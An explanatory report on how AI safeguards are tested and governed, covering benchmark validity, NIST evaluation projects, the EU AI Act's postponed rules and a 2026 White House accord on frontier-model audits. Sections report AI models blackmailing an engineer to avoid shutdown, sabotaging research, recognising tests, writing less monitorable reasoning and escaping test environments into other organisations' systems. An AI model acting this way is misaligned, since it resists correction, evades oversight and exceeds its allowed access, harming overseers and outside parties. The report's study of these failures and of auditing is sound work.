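The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

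| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the paper define the property it tested? | 78.2% did |
| If so, was the definition contested? | 47.8% of the definitions were |
| Did the benchmark use complete real-world tasks? | Fewer than 10% did |
| Did it take its tasks only from data that was easy to get? | 12.3% did |
| Did the paper use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests? | 16.0% did |
| Did it offer evidence that the benchmark was valid? | 53.4% did |

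Nearly every paper was weak in at least one area. "Harmlessness" was one of the contested properties, and it is close to what an organization is expected to demonstrate under MEASURE 2.6.

The percentages are less exact than they look. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The sample also excludes tests that AI companies released without peer review, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). So the review is better evidence about academic benchmarks in general than about tests of safeguards. But safeguards are probably not much easier to test than arithmetic, and the arithmetic tests have had problems.

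GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is an example. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid, but models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination: the test questions, or something close to them, had entered the training data. The same could happen to Birch if it published its 3,000 questions and its supplier trained the next model on internet text.

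Some of the review's eight recommendations would work well as controls. An assessor could check whether Birch had reported its sample size, kept some questions secret and analyzed the errors it found. She would need more judgment to assess the last recommendation, justifying the test's validity, because Birch could argue at length that its questions resemble patients' questions and still be wrong.

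### Training on something like the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a case in which a safeguard passed one test but did not improve results on others. Its researchers had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was an average over three scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of extra training. A token is a piece of text, often a short word.

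| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user about the user's own ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

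An assessor with only this test would rate the last two models as equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which tests for a broader range of misbehavior in different situations. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehavior in the audit. The model trained on giving advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior, although its training was much less like the original test.

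Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained it on invented dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on cases like those in the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

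Other kinds of broad training also carried over to new situations. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the documents resembled the test. In another, they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests. This helped a little, even though the model had no need to use the tools.

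Small details of a test can change its result. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. An assessor who used only the name Claude would have reported a lower rate of misbehavior.

Kutasov and colleagues note that the audit covers more situations than the original test but still a finite number, so even a 0% rate doesn't guarantee safety. They also note that most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that other companies may get different results with the same methods.

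Other evidence on training against tests is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to improve the scores without fixing the underlying problem, though the study's summary doesn't show that this is why the methods worked more broadly.

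The evidence on training with documents is also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same in realistic tests as one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer who copied Anthropic's method would still need to test whether it worked.

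In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov's results, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. An assessor should therefore ask for results from at least one test that looks quite different from the safeguard's training, and ask who checked that it differs.

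### From the test to ordinary use

A language model may respond differently if the situation looks like a test, whereas a server responds to a network scan the same way no matter who runs it.

A low misalignment score could come from good behavior, from the model recognizing the test, or from both, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, AI researcher Neel Nanda gave the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations but had also become much better at recognizing when it was being tested.

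The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The experts also found limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

One way to look for test recognition is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. To use these methods, an outside assessor would need access to the model's internals,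 which Birch itself may not have if it rents the model from a supplier.

More simply, Birch's pharmacists could grade a random sample of 500 real conversations each month, with patients' consent. The sample would contain questions patients actually ask, and there would be no test for the model to recognize. If the pharmacists found no dangerous answers in six months, the 3,000 conversations would again let Birch rule out rates much above one in 1,000. But if the supplier updated the model in the fourth month, only conversations after the update would be direct evidence about the new version. Sampling also can't replace testing before release, because pharmacists would find a dangerous answer only after a patient had received it.

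### A measure without a tolerance

Some properties already have a usable measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether models know facts in six fields, including health and law, and whether they admit when they don't. The firm defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 4% almost always declines when it can't answer correctly.

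The rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the figures for the two OpenAI models in the table. "Effort" is a setting for how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | – | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
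| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model's rate was 11% at high effort. A company that tested the model at one effort setting and sold it at the other could be wrong about the rate by a factor of almost three.

If a control required a hallucination rate below 10%, for instance, a company could pass with a model that knows very little and declines nearly every question. Both the hallucination rate, *h*, and the share of questions the model answers correctly, *a*, matter to a patient, because the share of all questions that the model gets wrong is (1 − *a*) × *h*.

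At maximum effort, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so it would fail a 10% limit on that share by a wide margin.

Compare it with an invented model that has an accuracy of 30% and a hallucination rate of 8%.

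| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 30 |
| Wrong | About 12 | About 6 |
| Partial or declined | About 9 | About 64 |

The cautious model would pass the 10% limit and give half as many wrong answers. Whether it is safer depends on what patients do when it declines to answer. It probably is if they call a pharmacist, but it may not be if they search for an answer on a forum.

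Neither number has an agreed tolerance. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5% in its overall index of model capabilities. Those weights help it rank models, but a hospital can't use them to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable. Someone has to decide that by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer.

The test also doesn't show how Birch's product would respond to a patient who leaves out an important symptom or asks the wrong question, because it measures factual recall across many fields. Birch could use the score to choose a supplier, but it would still need its own questions to test the product.

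### NIST's work on evaluation methods

NIST has several projects under way on how to test AI, and each deals with part of the problem.

The most general guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and noted that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

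A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, is about statistical uncertainty. NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show the advantages of generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Treating question difficulty separately helps an evaluator avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Birch had written only 300 questions and asked each one ten times. If the chatbot gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, the 3,000 answers would contain no more information than 300. A test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about ten in 1,000, instead of one in 1,000. NIST also notes that the method can estimate how difficult each question is, which would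 show whether most of a test was too easy to be informative.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 200-2, which helps organizations design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method. An organization starts from its own objectives and builds a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of testing events that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) NIST sought comments from buyers of AI and people who run evaluations.

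A tailored evaluation should be more valid than a general one, because Birch can build it around patients. Tailoring also makes comparison harder, because if Alder and Birch each designed their own events, a hospital would have to compare the designs before comparing the scores.

NIST is addressing contamination by keeping its test data private. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that developers can have their models assessed in a secure environment on datasets they haven't seen. The program began with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, so it can't yet be used to test a medicine chatbot.

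Another program, ARIA, evaluates how systems perform in varied real-world conditions. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that the program combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers and that its pilot covers language models. ARIA is the closest of these projects to what Birch needs, because people who talk to a chatbot will ask things that a team of pharmacists wouldn't think of.

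These projects and a November draft on measuring uplift give evaluators much better methods than they had when NIST wrote the AI RMF, but none of them sets a pass mark for a safeguard. The same gap exists in a best-practice guide published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI. The guide excludes the interpretation of results and the adversarial testing of safeguards. It also excludes evaluations of AI agents, though NAAIMES notes that many of the guide's practices apply to them and that other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, go into more depth.

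### Standards now or later

The main argument for waiting to set a standard is that a standard could entrench weak tests. Anthropic's experiment shows how a company could pass such a test without dishonesty. If a certificate had depended on the three fictional dilemmas, a developer could have earned it by training on similar ones, without improving on a separate audit.

Standards are also hard to change once people depend on them, so a bad test could stay in force for years after researchers stopped trusting it. Companies that had spent money to pass it would have a reason to defend it.

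The argument for adopting provisional controls now is that they produce the data needed to develop better tests. Insurers could compare cybersecurity controls only because many companies had already adopted them and reported which ones they used. If chatbot companies used the same definition of a dangerous answer and recorded their results, researchers could check whether companies with better scores later had fewer incidents. Without a shared control, each company would keep different records or none.

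AA-Omniscience shows that a test can change and still be useful for comparison. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Models scored an average of two points lower on the new version. The firm also published a new set of sample questions. Across 86 models, it reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions, partly because it adjusted the public set to match. If a later model did much better on the public questions, contamination would be an obvious possible explanation.

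However, a standards body usually can't revise its questions whenever it likes, as a private testing firm can. The case for starting now is therefore strongest if someone is responsible for collecting the results and has the power to replace the test. It is weaker for safeguards against rare catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, because years without a known failure could mean either that the safeguards worked or that nobody capable tried.

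A reasonable compromise is to standardize how organizations test and report before standardizing the pass mark. For a medicine chatbot, a provisional control might require the company to:

- define a dangerous answer in writing, with examples
- state the highest acceptable rate of dangerous answers as a number
- ask at least [number] different questions drawn from [source], at the settings patients will use
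- keep [share] of the questions away from everyone who trains or adjusts the model
- measure how many known dangerous answers the graders miss
- repeat the test every [interval] and before each new version of the model goes live
- report every result, including failures, to [body]

Alder would fail this control because it states its tolerance only as "low" and has no plan to retest when the model changes. Birch would have to do more work on its graders and its secret questions. Neither company could pass just by training on the test, as long as the secret questions did not leak.

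The control would still let a company choose a tolerance of one dangerous answer in ten, but a hospital could see that number and buy from someone else. A regulator that wanted to set a maximum could start from comparable results, though it would have to decide for itself how much harm to accept. To keep a weak test from lasting too long, the standards body could give the control an expiry date and renew it only after reviewing the incidents that the tests had missed.

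## The EU AI Act: legal requirements waiting for technical standards

Many of the requirements in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, are outcomes, like those in NIST's AI RMF. A company can ignore an AI RMF outcome it finds too vague, because the framework is voluntary, but the Act is binding. Standards bodies were supposed to supply the technical detail before the Act's requirements applied. They were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements.

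The postponed rules cover high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws can be high-risk too. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

### Accuracy and robustness in Article 15

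Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must also declare, in the instructions for use, the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

The Act doesn't specify which metric to use. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply for jobs, 50 are suitable, and an employer can choose between two résumé screeners.

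| | Screener that rejects everyone | Screener that finds most good applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants accepted | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 950 of 950 | 870 of 950 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 91% |

If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, the useless screener is more accurate, and its provider could truthfully declare 95%. Someone also has to decide which applicants were suitable. If the provider relies on recruiters' past decisions for this, a screener that reproduces the recruiters' prejudices will score well.

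The legislators knew that the measurements were missing. Article 15 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Commission also requested standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness. The table shows what such standards could add.

| Requirement in Article 15 | What an assessor can check today | What a standard could add |
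|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | That the provider chose a level | Suitable metrics for each type of system, and how to justify the level |
| Declared accuracy | That the instructions give a figure | How to build the test set and report uncertainty |
| Resilience to errors and faults | That the provider considered some | Which disturbances to test, such as a résumé in an unusual layout |
| Consistent performance over time | That later test results exist | When to repeat the tests |

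The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable". It also accepts specifications based on processes or methods. A standard could therefore meet the request and still let the provider choose the metric and the level, much as ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the test to the company. A standard couldn't sensibly set one accuracy figure for every high-risk system, but it could at least rule out the 95% claim.

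### How the presumption of compliance works

A harmonised standard takes effect in stages:

1. The Commission requests a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
2. A European standards body drafts it, consults on it and publishes it.
3. The Commission reviews the published text against the Act.
4. If the text is good enough, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
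5. From then on, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

Providers don't have to use the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove compliance. Without a standard, the provider of a résumé screener would have to persuade the authority that it chose a sensible metric and an appropriate level. With one, the provider could show that it followed the standard, and the authority would have to explain why that wasn't enough.

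Each cited standard has an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. Unlike NIST's references, the annex has legal effect, because it determines which of the Act's requirements the presumption of conformity covers.

A poor test would therefore do more damage in a harmonised standard than in a voluntary catalog. If the test didn't measure what it was supposed to, the authority would have to prove that a provider who passed it still didn't meet the Act's requirements.

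Some manufacturers also need the standards so that they can assess their own products. Certain product laws allow this if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. Until these exist for every requirement, including accuracy, the manufacturer will need an outside assessor.

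### Two missed deadlines

JTC 21, a joint technical committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is drafting the standards. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It based the request on its own proposal for the Act, so JTC 21 began writing standards for a law that the European Parliament and the member states were still changing.

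In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of significant delays, and they then missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025, the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act. It explained that the subjects were "technically complex and novel" and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC also missed that deadline, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

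They then tried to speed up. Longterm Wiki describes exceptional measures from October 2025 that let a draft skip its separate formal vote if it does well enough in the public enquiry vote.

The first standard to be completed was on quality management, called prEN 18286 in draft. It covers Article 17, which requires a provider to have a system of policies and procedures for complying with the Act. The newsletter adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, noted that 17 partner and liaison organizations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, could comment on drafts. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

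CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as applying to AI providers in any sector. The Commission wanted a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system in the Act. The consumer organization ANEC, which helped develop EN 18286, welcomed it for turning legal requirements into verifiable processes (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026).

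A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy of its résumé screener. Europe has finished a standard on governance before one on measurement, and the American banks' framework has the same imbalance.

As of October 2026, the rest of the requested standards were still in development. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together, but according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, JTC 21's overview will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

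The high-risk rules for hiring now apply from 2 December 2027. The Commission took three months to review and cite EN 18286. If the accuracy standard also takes three months, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish it by early March 2027 to give providers six months to use it before the rules apply. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

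The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, proposed postponing the rules. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments approved it on 29 June. The text became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have applied.

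| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Prohibitions added by the Omnibus | – | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

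In December 2026, therefore, no provider yet has to comply with Article 15.

In the recitals, which explain the purpose of an EU law, the legislators attributed the postponement to missing standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than could be justified.

The Commission had wanted the rules to start applying after it decided that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the governments made those dates fixed. The rules will now apply whether or not JTC 21 has finished, unless the EU changes the law again.

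Many systems will be exempt for longer. A company that puts a résumé screener on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. Companies and authorities may well disagree about whether retraining on new data is such a change. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

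The cybersecurity part of Article 15 may be settled first. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. That law's first standard is dated 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. AI security can draw on existing work, as it does in NIST's overlays, but there is much less existing work on the accuracy of a résumé screener.

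### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). These rules have no harmonised standards either, and by October the Commission had not requested any. The Commission points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025.

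The Code's safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Its Commitment 8 covers who in the company is responsible for this "systemic risk".

| Measure | What an assessor could check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1: Define and allocate four responsibilities for risk | Names and duties in the provider's safety framework | Whether those people can stop a release |
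| 8.2: Give them appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | Budgets, headcounts and access rights | How much is appropriate |
| 8.3: Promote a healthy risk culture | Staff surveys and records of concerns raised | What counts as healthy |

The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The Code describes an arrangement that will normally satisfy the measure, in which the executive in charge of support and monitoring can't also run the research or product development that may create the risk. An assessor could check this against an organization chart, so Measure 8.1 is more testable than most of the AI RMF.

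Even so, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that Measure 8.1 needs more clarification than Measures 8.2 and 8.3. The study appeared on 28 October, almost three months after enforcement began. It interprets the commitment from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text. It offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which is a start on an assessment procedure, but only implementation priorities for the other two.

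A provider could meet all of Commitment 8 and still release a dangerous model, because the commitment covers who manages the risk, not how large the risk is. Other parts of the Code cover testing, where the provider again has to choose many of its own thresholds.

The Code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. The legislators described the legal effect of such codes as "limited".

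### Explaining the delay

Some people see the postponement as proof that a regulator can't enforce rules that specify only outcomes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the Act started to apply, according to adamleonsmith. Legislators similarly warned in the Omnibus that without them, member states might interpret the rules differently. Authorities in 27 countries would each have to decide how accurate a résumé screener should be, so a provider that passed in France could fail in Germany.

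Others blame the way Europe makes standards. After questions to the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21, a complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. She has now asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). In October, the Commission proposed changes to speed up standardization and give smaller companies more of a say (EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026)).

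These aims can conflict. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that more than 160 people attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in May 2025. Including more small companies and civil society groups would make the standards fairer but probably wouldn't speed them up. Skipping the formal vote saves time but removes a chance to object. The Commission is also partly to blame for the timetable because it ordered the standards before the law was final.

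A third explanation is pressure to deregulate. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's proposals were a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy. He warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes that only bought time.

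The missing standards were a real reason for the postponement, as CEN and CENELEC had reported delays fourteen months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. But postponement was also a political choice, because the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late. The legislators also loosened rules that had little to do with standards. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning. A wish to reduce the burden on companies explains that change better than the delays at JTC 21.

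The law that postponed the requirements also set an outcome-based rule without waiting for a harmonised standard, so the postponement doesn't show that outcomes can never be enforced alone. The rule, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this but readily does it, the ban applies unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators gave examples of such safeguards, including refusal training and filters.

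Enforcement is easier there because an investigator can try the system and recognize a failure. Compliance with the general-purpose model rules is harder to judge, but the rules cover relatively few companies, and one specialized regulator, the Commission's AI Office, enforces them. Enforcement is harder for résumé screeners because many national authorities will have to apply Article 15 to many providers, and the rejection of a good applicant looks just like a correct rejection.

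## The 2026 White House Accord: outside audits of developers' internal controls

The EU postponed its rules partly because the standards weren't ready, whereas six companies in the United States have agreed to hire auditors a month before their standards are due.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In December, the White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX. The text, about a page long, covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models.

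Before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments.

### Four layers

The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

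| Layer | What the company commits to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking | Which capabilities, how closely, and what counts as a failure |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes the problems | Whether the team is independent of the people who run the controls |
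| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working | Who qualifies, and what counts as working |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | How often it meets, and whether it can stop a release |

The first layer is closer to a control objective than to a control. For example, the companies agreed to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The aim is clear, but each company still has to choose the measures to achieve it.

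The other layers resemble ordinary corporate governance. Schuett (2023) had already proposed that AI developers set up an internal audit team that is independent of senior management, assesses how the company manages risk, and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that such a team could examine the model (whether its refusals hold up), the systems around it (whether the weights are safe), or the company's governance (whether anyone can block a release). A company could also outsource internal audit, but if it used its outside auditor, the second and third layers would effectively be a single layer.

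### Auditors in December, standards in January

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House's statement.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
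|---|---|
| Set up its internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

An auditor who starts on 31 December may therefore have no standards to audit against for a month. She could usefully spend that month getting access to the company's systems, learning how the monitoring works and pointing out any draft standard too vague to test. But if she writes the standards, she will later be judging her own work. The board committee could also end up reviewing compliance with standards that the company adopted the same day.

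There is no date for finishing the first audit or for putting the controls fully into practice, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Faisal also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company will write its own. But in September the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Faisal reports that they will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that would be an obvious place to draft common standards. With less than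 two months left, the companies seem more likely to have separate standards in January, and common ones could follow.

The same statement describes the internal team and the auditor as being there "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, this means watching a model for dangerous behavior, which is operating a control. The Accord's auditor instead checks whether the control works. The wording may just be loose, but a company needs to know which of the two jobs it is hiring for.

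### Two clean audits

An auditor needs criteria (what counts as working), a scope (which models and uses she examines), evidence (records, access and tests of her own) and enough independence to report bad news. For a hardware inventory, NIST supplies the criteria in CM-08 and lists possible evidence in SP 800-53A. An auditor hired under the Accord must get both elsewhere, most likely from the company she is auditing.

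Suppose two developers, Cedar and Elm, each have software that monitors models for attempts to access systems without authorization. Each company writes its own standard and hires a competent, honest auditor.

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The software catches at least 90% of attempts | The software reviews a random 5% of sessions |
| Scope | Tests, internal use and public products | Public products only |
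| Evidence | The auditor stages 200 attempts, and the software catches 188 | Logs show that the software reviewed 5% of sessions |
| Result | Pass | Pass |

Both auditors could truthfully report that the controls worked as intended. But if each company's public product made 100 such attempts a month, each in a separate session, Cedar's software would miss about six, assuming the real attempts resemble the staged ones. Elm's would miss about 95, even if it recognized every attempt it reviewed. Elm's audit also left out test environments, where the incidents before the Accord began.

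Cedar caught 94% of the staged attempts. If it had set a stricter minimum of 95%, it would have failed, and Elm would still have passed. Companies that write their own standards therefore have a reason to write easy ones, especially if customers see only the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes making this difference visible through AI Assurance Levels, which would standardize which conclusions an audit can and cannot support. The first level would be the baseline for frontier AI, and the second would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The paper also recommends auditing the whole organization, including internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, which would have prevented Elm from limiting its audit to public products. Assurance levels wouldn't supply Elm's missing detection rate, though, because someone would still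 have to decide what rate is good enough.

### Who checks the auditors

Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. She also thinks the assessments require expertise in both model behavior and company auditing, and people with one may lack the other.

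Schellman sells such assessments, so Desai's remedies, particularly accreditation, call for some caution, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the four commitments. If anything, the problem goes beyond who qualifies as an assessor. Cedar's and Elm's auditors could meet all her requirements for qualifications and independence and still produce reports that aren't comparable. Desai does ask assessors to use "defined criteria", but that wouldn't make the reports comparable, because each auditor already had a defined criterion.

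Others have proposed supervising the auditors. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of the auditing paper, describes a recommendation for an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Trump said at the signing that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members.

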